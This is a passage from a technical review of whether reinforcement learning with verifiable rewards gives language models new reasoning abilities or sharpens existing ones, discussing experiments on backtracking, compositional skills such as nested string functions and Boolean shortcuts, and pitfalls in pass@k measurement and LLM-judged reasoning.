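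Tang and colleagues describe the growth as "length inertia". Their model wrote longer and longer answers even to easy questions it already got right on the first attempt. Doubling the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average length but brought little extra reward. For the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero, they later collected the shortest correct traces, cut the redundant parts and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, so probably much of the text they removed had not been helping.

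The multiplication experiment is the best answer to this objection. The same algorithm, with the same averaging, lengthened traces much more in the model that had learned to check than in the one that hadn't. Averaging alone does not obviously explain that difference.

Traces can also get shorter. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median length fell during reinforcement learning for both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found in its own experiments that the starting model's longer traces tended to earn less reward, and suggests that training may have pushed the model towards short ones for this reason. Neither result contradicts *e3*, which predicts growth only where longer traces succeed more often. Trace length is therefore a poor test of the chaining explanation unless one also measures whether the extra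 attempts help.

### Checking and backtracking before training

Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but its traces with this reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't create the habit. This counts against a strong version of discovery but fits chaining, which requires the habit to exist already.

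Gandhi and colleagues trained two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with PPO for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked far more often than Llama.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The traces showed backtracking, sometimes combined with other strategies such as checking. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. To test whether longer responses would have been enough, they also fine-tuned Llama on traces of similar length filled with placeholder text, and its accuracy stayed at about 30–35%. Traces that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers helped as much as correct ones, so Llama must have gained from the behaviours rather than from the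 solutions.

When Llama had been shown examples of all the strategies together, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking but reduced setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Late in training, Qwen stopped using phrases such as "let's verify" to introduce its checks and simply tried one combination after another, so counting those phrases can miss a search that is still going on.

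Countdown might be a special case, so Gandhi and colleagues also gave Llama further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text chosen for these behaviours. This pretraining again brought Llama up to Qwen's level, while a similar amount of text with few such behaviours did not. Another language model had rewritten both sets of text as questions with worked solutions, so the training was closer to distillation than ordinary pretraining is. The reinforcement learning still used Countdown, where answers are unusually easy to check.

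### One long search or many separate attempts

In the p^k model, ten attempts in one trace succeed exactly as often as ten separate traces with a perfect outside checker. One long trace is better only if later attempts benefit from earlier ones, or if no checker is available to pick out the right answer. A trace also needs more computation per token as it grows, because the model uses all the earlier text at each step.

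Earlier attempts can even do harm. *Re²* (2026) reports that wrong traces grew noticeably longer than correct ones under DAPO, because the model often tried to fix a flawed beginning. The paper proposes training the model to abandon such a trace and start over.

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. For each game, one model learned from records of a systematic search, including its dead ends, and the other learned only from correct solutions. Given equal computation, the first wrote out one long search, while the second produced several independent solutions and succeeded if any was right. Independent solutions did better in Countdown, but the long search did better in Sudoku, which requires many more successive choices.

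The searching model was at a disadvantage in Countdown because it had learned from a search program that solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and because it had learned to write out every step. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of the training traces, the searching model performed about as well as the direct model.

They then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO. At the largest budget, the searching model solved nearly 70% of puzzles, well above the program it had learned from, and its searches resembled that program's less than before. The direct model solved 42.5% of puzzles on a single attempt, but it could already solve these within 64 attempts before GRPO, and extra attempts now helped it much less. GRPO thus produced something close to chaining in the searching model and sharpening in the direct model. The main difference was that only the searching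 model had seen examples of recovering from a dead end.

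## Whether knowing the parts is enough to learn the combination

A harder test of the chaining explanation is whether RLVR can teach a model to combine primitive skills (single operations, such as applying one function) that it has only practised separately. Linking attempts with checks is one kind of combination. More often, the output of one operation has to become the input of the next, and experiments have reached opposite conclusions about whether RLVR can teach this.

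### Nested string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a task from 25 string functions, such as removing vowels or duplicating every character, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned, first applied single functions with their definitions in the prompt. The researchers then removed the definitions and trained the model on its own correct traces, so that it had to memorise what each function did.

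The next stage was reinforcement learning with DAPO, which rewarded the model for producing the correct final string. One version of the model trained on single functions and another on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this stage, nested to the same depths as in training and to greater ones.

Practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper nesting. Errors on single functions can't explain this, since 90% accuracy per function would give about 81% on pairs. Practice on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never trained on either depth.

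RFT on the same pairs mostly failed, reaching 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. In a sample of errors on three-function problems, more than half of the RFT model's responses ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no sampled response ignored the nesting, and the most common error was a mistake within a single function.

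On five nested functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank as samples increased, as it did in Yue and colleagues' tests. Yuan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks full of problems the base model can already solve hide this kind of learning.

Another experiment tested whether the ability carries over to Countdown. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and reinforcement learning that included nested pairs raised it to 35%, without any Countdown practice in that stage. A model that had never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely. The transfer is surprising, but it may be partly sharpening, since the model could already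 solve 17% of the puzzles before reinforcement learning.

The main doubt about the string experiment is that Llama could perhaps already combine functions, since its pretraining presumably included a great deal of code with nested function calls. Fine-tuning on about 116,000 traces with single functions may then have taught it to expect only one function, which would explain why so many responses ignored the nesting. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored a habit the model had before fine-tuning.

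Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar effect with facts about invented people. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had memorised some of the facts and had to read others in the prompt. After fine-tuning on questions that needed only one of these sources, it scored 24–35% on mixed questions, which needed both. GRPO on mixed questions then improved accuracy greatly, but only when the model had already learned to use both sources. Fine-tuning directly on mixed questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but 18% on questions involving relations absent from training. However, the single-source questions already required linking two to five facts, so the model had practised chaining before GRPO and only had to learn to do it across sources.

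### A model with a known past

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar with 20 symbols, so that they could control what it had seen. Each rule lets a symbol expand into a longer string or that string contract back into the symbol. They pretrained the model on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In reinforcement learning, it had to contract a long string to one target symbol. The reward depended on the final symbol and the format, so the model could earn it even if some of its steps broke the rules.

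The researchers made problems hard by limiting traces to 256 tokens. The ordinary route, one contraction at a time, fitted within the limit at level 1. It was one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. Training used levels 1 to 3, with 60% of the problems from level 1.

With 1,024 samples per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems. It solved 10 of 16 at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. Its failures at levels 4 and 5 imply, with 95% confidence, an average success rate below about one in 11,000 at those levels. After GRPO, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 samples.

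It did so by merging steps. Suppose the rules allow ae to contract to c, and bc to contract to a. Normally, bae becomes bc and then a, but the trained model learned to write bae → a directly. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Later, the model learned to make independent contractions at the same time. By the end, most of its merged steps reused patterns that had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was accumulating methods.

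This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure out of simpler ones, because pretraining contained no merged steps. But the token limit created much of the difficulty, and the step-by-step method might have worked with a higher limit. The result also differs from the chaining that Setlur and colleagues described, where combining skills makes traces longer, because the combinations here made solutions short enough to fit within the limit.

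RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced plenty of shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by calculating how GRPO treats any feature of a trace, such as a particular shortcut. In a group of G traces with n successes, suppose k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures contain the feature. Adding up their advantages gives

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

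Suppose two of eight traces succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and four of the six failures. The shortcut is in 50% of the successes but 67% of the failures, so the advantages of the traces containing it sum to about −0.58, and GRPO makes it less likely. RFT still trains the model to copy the shortcut from the successful trace.

With unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT would push the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning, which may be why RFT did well early on. The later gap between the two methods comes from RFT repeatedly imitating small batches of traces.

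Pretraining had to supply more than the single steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions, which also changed how often one contraction followed another. With the weakest preference, GRPO never reliably produced merged steps. They then made a dataset with as many contractions as the data for one of the more successful runs, but fewer in a row. A model pretrained on it did about as badly as one pretrained with no preference for contractions. So the model benefited from having seen the parts used in sequence, even though the sequences weren't aimed at solving anything.

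### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logic gates with unfamiliar tokens and fine-tuned the model to eliminate one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers given within 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 samples. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty beyond the limit, using 16 samples. All of these solutions used a valid merged step.

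The researchers also checked which shortcuts the model could apply to new circuits, where X and Y stand for any expression:

| Shortcut | Required during GRPO | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third shortcut closely resembles the first two, because in all three the bracketed part always has the same value and drops out. The fourth relies on a different law of logic, and the model never applied it. So the model had learned an operation it could apply to new variables and to a closely related case, but not a general ability to merge steps. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included Boolean algebra, which could have helped. But the fourth shortcut is a textbook law too, so the model wasn't simply recalling everything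 in that data.

### When the parts were not enough

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a negative result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their problems used arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers replaced by arbitrary labels. Some asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to both kinds, then trained it with GRPO on problems with three to five parts, where each answer was needed for the next part.

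Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on these problems. When the fine-tuning data also included problems with two parts, the same kind of reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on problems with three to five parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend an existing ability to combine skills but does not teach it from scratch. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the results on string functions.

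*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested the disagreement more directly, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and a trace was rewarded only if every intermediate string was correct.

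Qu fine-tuned three small models until each performed F and G almost perfectly on its own. Some versions also trained on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. All then went through 150 GRPO updates. Their accuracy on mixed problems, before and after GRPO, was:

| Mixed examples seen | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
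| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Without mixed examples, no model solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. The two Qwen models stayed at zero after GRPO, but Gemma improved greatly. Looking for the reason, Qu found that before GRPO, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples each. If Gemma solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts.

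So perfect primitive skills were not enough to learn the combination, but a very low success rate on the whole task could be enough. The 9,600 failures on the test problems show only that a model's average success rate was below about one in 3,200, and Gemma's may have been well below that.

Mastering every part in isolation wasn't necessary either. Qu trained some models on F alone and then on 300 mixed examples, and they still almost always failed to perform G by itself. Yet GRPO raised their accuracy on mixed problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%, so they must have learned to use G only as part of a longer solution.

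### How perfect parts can make a failing whole

A model can perform both operations perfectly and never combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the situations a model meets in training. It represents a task as a dependency graph, in which each node is one use of a skill and each arrow carries a result to the next use. The simplest graphs repeat one skill in a chain. Others alternate between skills, and the hardest split into branches whose results must later be merged.

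He et al. used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on data structure operations, such as inserting a number into a list or deleting one from a search tree. They trained one version on single operations and another on whole sequences. Training on single operations led to little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved performance on both. On branching tasks, the accuracy of the model trained on single operations fell to almost zero as the problems grew, even though it performed the individual steps nearly perfectly. The same asymmetry appeared for mixed sequences with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in a small test where models had to make several software calls to answer one request.

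Their theory gives an upper limit on how often a model that has learned the parts will fail at the whole:

failure rate on whole tasks ≤ C × error rate on single operations

Here C is a coverage factor. For each situation that arises in correct solutions, one divides the number of times it arises per task by its share of the single-operation training data, and C is the largest result. If situations appear in the training data in the same proportions as in a ten-step task, C is 10, so an error rate of 1% on single operations guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% on the full task.

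C can be far larger if whole tasks involve situations that are rare in training. Suppose every whole task includes a step that makes up only 0.1% of the single-operation data, such as deleting from an unusually shaped tree. C is then at least 1,000. A model that always gets this step wrong and everything else right would score 99.9% on single operations and fail every whole task. If tasks have branches, the model must also choose which operation to do next. Single-operation problems don't include that choice, so even a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee success on whole tasks.

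In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with string functions. When they left a function out of reinforcement learning, practising it on its own did not restore the model's ability to use it in combinations, but practising combinations that contained it did. Reinforcement learning on combinations also made the model as accurate on single functions as training on those functions directly did.

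These results and the positive ones both indicate that training on parts alone is a poor way to teach combinations, since Yuan and colleagues also found that practice on single functions didn't teach nesting. The results conflict on whether a model that knows only the parts can learn from rewards on combined problems.

### Which steps the reward favours

When a model does sometimes solve the whole problem, reinforcement learning still has to strengthen the right steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study this with a simplified model that already has every skill and must learn which one to use at each step. For each choice, they define a task-advantage ratio:

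chance of success if the model makes this choice / chance of success if it doesn't

Training makes a choice more likely when the ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. If the correct choice has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates needed grows at most roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a solution twice as long takes at most about four times as many updates.

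The advantage of a correct decision can also be tiny. Suppose the answer is the product of a hidden selection of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the model must decide for each number whether to include it. With one or more wrong decisions, the answer is still right half the time, so a correct decision helps only if all the others are correct too. With 20 numbers and a model that starts by guessing, a correct decision raises the chance of success by only about one part in 500,000. Learning then takes exponentially longer as the problem grows, even though half of all attempts earn a reward.

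A second example shows how rewards can lead a model to the wrong procedure. The model makes two choices, each A or B. AA is always correct, BB is correct on half of the problems, and AB and BA are always wrong. Let p be the probability that the model chooses A at each step. If its first choice is A, it succeeds with probability p. If its first choice is B, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Choosing A first is more likely to succeed only when p is greater than 1/3, and below that, rewards favor B.

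A model that starts with p = 0.25 and one that starts with p = 0.4 both succeed on about 34% of attempts. But training moves the first to BB, where it gets stuck at 50% accuracy, and the second to AA, where it reaches 100%. So what a model learns depends on whether its initial successes come from the right procedure, as well as on how often it succeeds.

The theory assumes that training only redistributes probability among fixed skills, so it can't describe a model that improves the skills themselves. It also covers only training on successful traces, as in RFT, so it can't explain why GRPO did so much better than RFT on nested functions.

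Kong and colleagues derive similar conditions for strengthening a particular step. The model must sometimes take the step in its own attempts, and traces that include it must succeed more often than traces that don't. The effect is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × difference in success rate

where p is the share of traces that include the step. If the step appears in one trace in a thousand, the effect is about 250 times weaker than if it appears in half of them.

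### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Exposure to combinations before reinforcement learning | Training problems | Success on combined problems before reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Probably nested code in pretraining | Two nested functions | 5% on three functions | Large gains, also at greater depths |
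| Abdulsalam and colleagues, grammar | Random chains of single steps | Mostly short enough to solve step by step | 10 of 16 level 1 problems within 1,024 samples | Large gains |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chains of facts from one source | Chains across two sources | 24–35% | Large gains |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Multi-step problems, but none with linked parts | Three to five linked parts | A blind guess succeeds 9% of the time | No gain |
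| Qu, Qwen models | No mixed examples in fine-tuning | Two to four mixed operations | None in 9,600 samples | No gain |
| Qu, Gemma | No mixed examples in fine-tuning | Two to four mixed operations | Six of 2,000 training problems within 64 samples | 0% → 47.6% |

Differences in the models' initial success rates are the most convincing explanation for why Yuan and colleagues' results differ from Qu's. The string model already solved 5% of problems with three functions. At that rate, 56% of groups of sixteen attempts contain at least one success, which gives GRPO plenty to learn from. The Qwen models' failures on the test problems are consistent with a success rate of at most one in 3,200, at which only about one group in 200 would contain a success. Qu's experiment also supports this explanation causally, because adding 100 mixed examples raised both Qwen models' success rates above zero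 and GRPO then worked.

This explanation fits *Select and Improve* less well. Its answers come from only 11 possible values, so a model guessing blindly would be right about 9% of the time, and 53% of groups of eight guesses would contain at least one correct answer. If the model gave answers in the right format, it was probably rewarded for lucky guesses, which gave it little information about how to link the parts. The task-advantage theory predicts slow learning in that case. A model is very unlikely to guess a transformed string, so a reward in the string task is much better evidence that the model applied the functions correctly. Scoring the starting model's traces for correct reasoning, not just correct answers, would test this explanation.

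The curriculum also differed. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, the easiest combinations, and the model then combined three and four functions without training on them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning with combinations of three parts. In the grammar, most training problems could be solved without merged steps, so the model could earn rewards and improve its basic skills for thousands of iterations before it needed them.

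The task format may also have mattered. Nested function calls are ordinary Python, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has probably seen very many of them. The linked arithmetic problems required a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to label an intermediate answer and use it in a new part. That model had already been fine-tuned on up to 20 passes through 2,048 solutions to one-part problems, which could have trained it to stop after one part. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a less likely explanation, because even with a coefficient of 0.05, ideal training could multiply the odds of a correct trace by exp(20), or nearly 500 million.

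It is harder to judge whether Qu's models trained for long enough. They had only 150 updates, whereas merged steps in the grammar began to spread after about 5,000 iterations, and Sun and colleagues' DELTA model scored below 1% for about 450 steps before suddenly improving. But the DELTA model succeeded occasionally during that time, which the two Qwen models may never have done.

The effect of having seen combinations is also hard to separate from the effect of early success, because a model that has seen examples of combinations succeeds more often at first. One test would be to give the *Select and Improve* model no examples of linked parts and start its reinforcement learning on two-part problems. If it then learned to solve problems with three to five parts, the original failure would have been due to the curriculum. If it still failed, despite solving some problems with correct reasoning,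 that would be much stronger evidence that a model needs to see combinations before it can learn them from rewards.

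## What counts as a new ability

Part of the dispute between sharpening and discovery is about definitions, because the same proportional increase in the odds of a correct trace can count as either. Suppose training multiplies those odds by 1,000 on two problems. If the base model solved the easier problem 1% of the time, the trained model solves it 91% of the time. If the base model solved the harder one once in 100,000 attempts, the trained model solves it about 1% of the time. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model already had a 92% chance of solving the easier problem at least once, so the gain there counts as sharpening. Its chance on the harder problem was only 0.3%, and training raised that to 92%, so the gain there counts as discovery.

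### How many failures count as absence

A language model gives practically every trace some probability, so a trace can be meaningfully "absent from the base model" only if this refers to the model's effective support, meaning the traces likely to appear in a given number of samples. Wu and colleagues apply this idea to problems, counting a problem as within a model's effective support if at least one of n responses passes the check. Because one correct response is enough, this measure can miss the loss of four out of five ways of solving a problem.

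The definition also has to include the sampling settings. Wu and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a probability of 1%, and more likely tokens already fill the 95%. Ordinary sampling would choose it once in a hundred times, but top-p sampling never would. A temperature below 1 also makes unlikely tokens rarer. If the model's only other option has a probability of 99%, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the 1% token to about 0.05%. The base model could therefore fail thousands of times because of these settings.

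Even with the settings fixed, zero successes only set an upper limit on the success rate. After n failures, the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Samples | Highest plausible success rate if all fail | Chance of solving a problem with a 0.1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 64% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 99.97% |

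So a failure at pass@256 doesn't even show that the success rate is below 1%. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that extra samples rarely solve new problems once the number of samples is large enough. But the share of problems solved can seem to level off and then rise again. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL's starting model solved 48% of the dice puzzles with 1,024 samples and 54% with 2,048, then 86% with 4,096 and 100% with 8,192.

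That late jump is unexpectedly large. On average, each extra sample should add less than the one before, so going from 2,048 to 4,096 samples should add at most twice as much as going from 1,024 to 2,048. Instead, it added 32 points, compared with 6 for the previous doubling. The scores move in steps of 2 percentage points, which suggests the test had about 50 problems, so chance may explain part of the jump. But the starting model's score on the 20-vertex graph problems makes a similar jump, from 41% to 76%, so the testing conditions may have differed between sample budgets.

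Chance can also make a model appear to gain or lose the ability to solve a problem. If a model solves a problem once in 2,048 attempts on average, a run of 2,048 attempts has a 63% chance of solving it. If the unchanged model were run twice, exactly one of the two runs would solve the problem 47% of the time. In one of Wu and colleagues' language tests, a trained model and its starting model each solved 12 of 50 problems, but only 10 were the same. Sampling the starting model twice would show how much of this difference is due to chance.

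The choice of budget depends on the claim. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns researchers not to switch between them to make a result look better. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) uses pass@k to estimate what reinforcement learning can reach, because training can reward a correct trace only if the model samples it. The relevant budget is then roughly the number of attempts in the training run, although practice on other problems can also help.

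### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With thousands of attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested the already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved all of them within 8,192 samples. This is weak evidence of ability, because picking one of the 30 values at random would solve any given problem within 256 guesses 99.98% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems with 256 attempts per problem and 64% with 1,024.

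Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights

k(1 − τ)^(k − 1)

With k = 1, all values of τ count equally. With k = 1,024, about 95% of the weight falls on values below 0.3%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the share of problems the model solved at least a fifth of the time rose from 14.9% to 22.7% after GRPO. The share it solved at least four-fifths of the time rose from 1.1% to 12.0%.

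A higher Cover@τ score after training doesn't rule out sharpening, which would also make the model more reliable. A high threshold excludes rare but sound solutions along with lucky guesses. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study on electronic health records, requires the model to give the correct answer significantly more often than random guessing would, which is a more suitable threshold for tasks with few possible answers.

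A more direct remedy is to check the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. They computed pass@k as usual but counted a trace as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. To judge the reasoning, they prompted a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to go through the solution step by step, list calculation errors, invalid inferences, misused concepts and missing steps, and then answer yes or no. It judged each trace three times, and they reported separate results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times.

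Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The difference was small on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could solve the problems with correct reasoning within a few samples. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

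One of the base model's rejected solutions shows how a flawed trace can pass an answer check. The problem asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. For two, three and four blue corners, the model counted 20, 40 and 46 valid colourings. The correct numbers are 28, 56 and 22, but both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. The match may be luck, or the model may have memorised the answer, since the problem had been public for months before Qwen2.5 came out.

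### Can the judge be trusted?

The judge's mistakes could distort the comparison in either direction. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed traces, and the base model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning 20 times, the judge will accept at least one of these traces 64% of the time. Such mistakes mostly help the base model, so they would make the trained model's lead look smaller than it is.

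Wrong rejections would exaggerate the trained model's lead over the base model. If the judge rejects 30% of sound traces at random, a model with only one sound trace for a problem loses credit for it 30% of the time, but a model with ten almost never does. On hard problems, the base model is more likely to have only one sound trace. Because the judge is told to look for missing steps, it could also wrongly reject more traces from a model that writes short solutions. Judging each trace three times gives limited protection, because the same judge may repeat its mistake.

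In the 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report reading traces by hand to check whether the judge had wrongly rejected any. They read traces from problems where the base model's pass@k was low but positive, and fell to zero when the reasoning also had to be correct. They agreed that the errors the judge found were serious enough to reject the traces. Yue and colleagues' hand checks, on a smaller base model, found sound reasoning behind most rare successes. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because both sets of checks covered few problems.

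Wen and colleagues also explain how training can improve a model's reasoning even though the reward doesn't depend on it. GRPO reinforces whatever is more common in successes than in failures, so it reinforces sound reasoning if sound reasoning succeeds more often. This explanation is compatible with sharpening, because it requires the model to already reason soundly some of the time. After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but many of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

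### Programs are harder to guess

Lucky guesses should matter less in programming, because a program has to give the right output on every test. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On version 6 of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, the trained model led its starting model by about 10% at every budget from 1 to 1,024 samples. Wen and colleagues compared the same two models and found clear gains on most of the six LiveCodeBench versions. They also found a lasting gap on version 6 for a second trained model, Skywork-OR1. At large sample budgets, that gap came entirely from medium and hard problems.

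Wu and colleagues tested both trained models against the same starting model and found no such gap. With 2,048 samples on version 6, the AceReason model solved 63.4% of problems and its starting model 64.1%. The trained model solved one problem that the starting model didn't, and failed two that the starting model solved. The larger number of samples is unlikely to explain the different result, since the starting model would have had to gain about 10 points from the last 1,024 samples while the trained model gained almost nothing. Differences in the prompts, the tests or the exact set of problems may matter more. Yue and colleagues' programming results also favoured the starting models, so programming doesn't settle the dispute either.

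Tests don't catch every wrong program either. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports that the tests in one public training set didn't cover unusual inputs, so they accepted programs that later failed the official tests. When the researchers added problems with weak tests to the training data, accuracy on the evaluation set suddenly dropped partway through training.

### Answer format and test size

The answer checker also affects what looks like a new ability. When asked for the prime factors of 561, ProRL's starting model might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17", but the checker accepted only "3 × 11 × 17". Wu and colleagues' more lenient scoring accepted both. Learning the required format makes a model more useful to a program that reads its answers, but it isn't a new reasoning ability.

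Small tests add more uncertainty. According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), average accuracy on AIME 2024 has a standard deviation of 1.8 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.7 with 64. Extra samples don't reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. If a model can solve 80% of problems of this kind, its coverage on a random set of 30 would have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

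Comparing two models on the same problems helps, but only the problems where their results differ are informative. On AIME 2025, ProRL gained two problems and lost four relative to its starting model, with 8,192 samples each. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 69% of the time. But across all of Wu and colleagues' tests, the same model lost 163 problems and gained 36, which chance can't plausibly explain.

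### Twenty steps

Even with perfect measurements, whether an ability counts as new depends on whether one looks at whole traces or single steps. Suppose a problem requires twenty steps, the base model gets each one right half the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the chance rises to 0.95^20, or about 36%.

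For each step, this is plain sharpening, because the base model already succeeds every other time. For the whole trace, it looks like discovery. The base model would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of one success, while the trained model needs seven. Shorter problems show how one gives way to the other:

| Steps | Base model, 1 sample | Base model, 256 samples | Trained model, 1 sample |
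|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | almost 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 36% |

Training on twenty-step problems alone would almost never produce a reward. But with five-step problems, about 40% of groups of sixteen attempts contain at least one success. A model could get better at individual steps by training on the five-step problems, and then solve longer problems that it had no practical chance of solving before.

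### An experiment with single operations

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on problems they generated from four artificial systems: arithmetic in a letter code, a simplified three-rotor cipher machine, sequences of knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's cube. In the cipher system, for example, combining the states A,C,Z and B,B,C means adding their letters position by position, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, which gives B,D,B.

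The models were two versions of Qwen3-4B, two Llama models and two Gemma models, most or all of them already fine-tuned. They were trained with GRPO on 12,800 problems that each required one operation. Training made one pass through the set, in 100 steps of 128 problems. The 800 test problems required two to five operations.

Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was 60%. Wang and colleagues conclude that sharpening single operations can create a new ability to solve longer problems.

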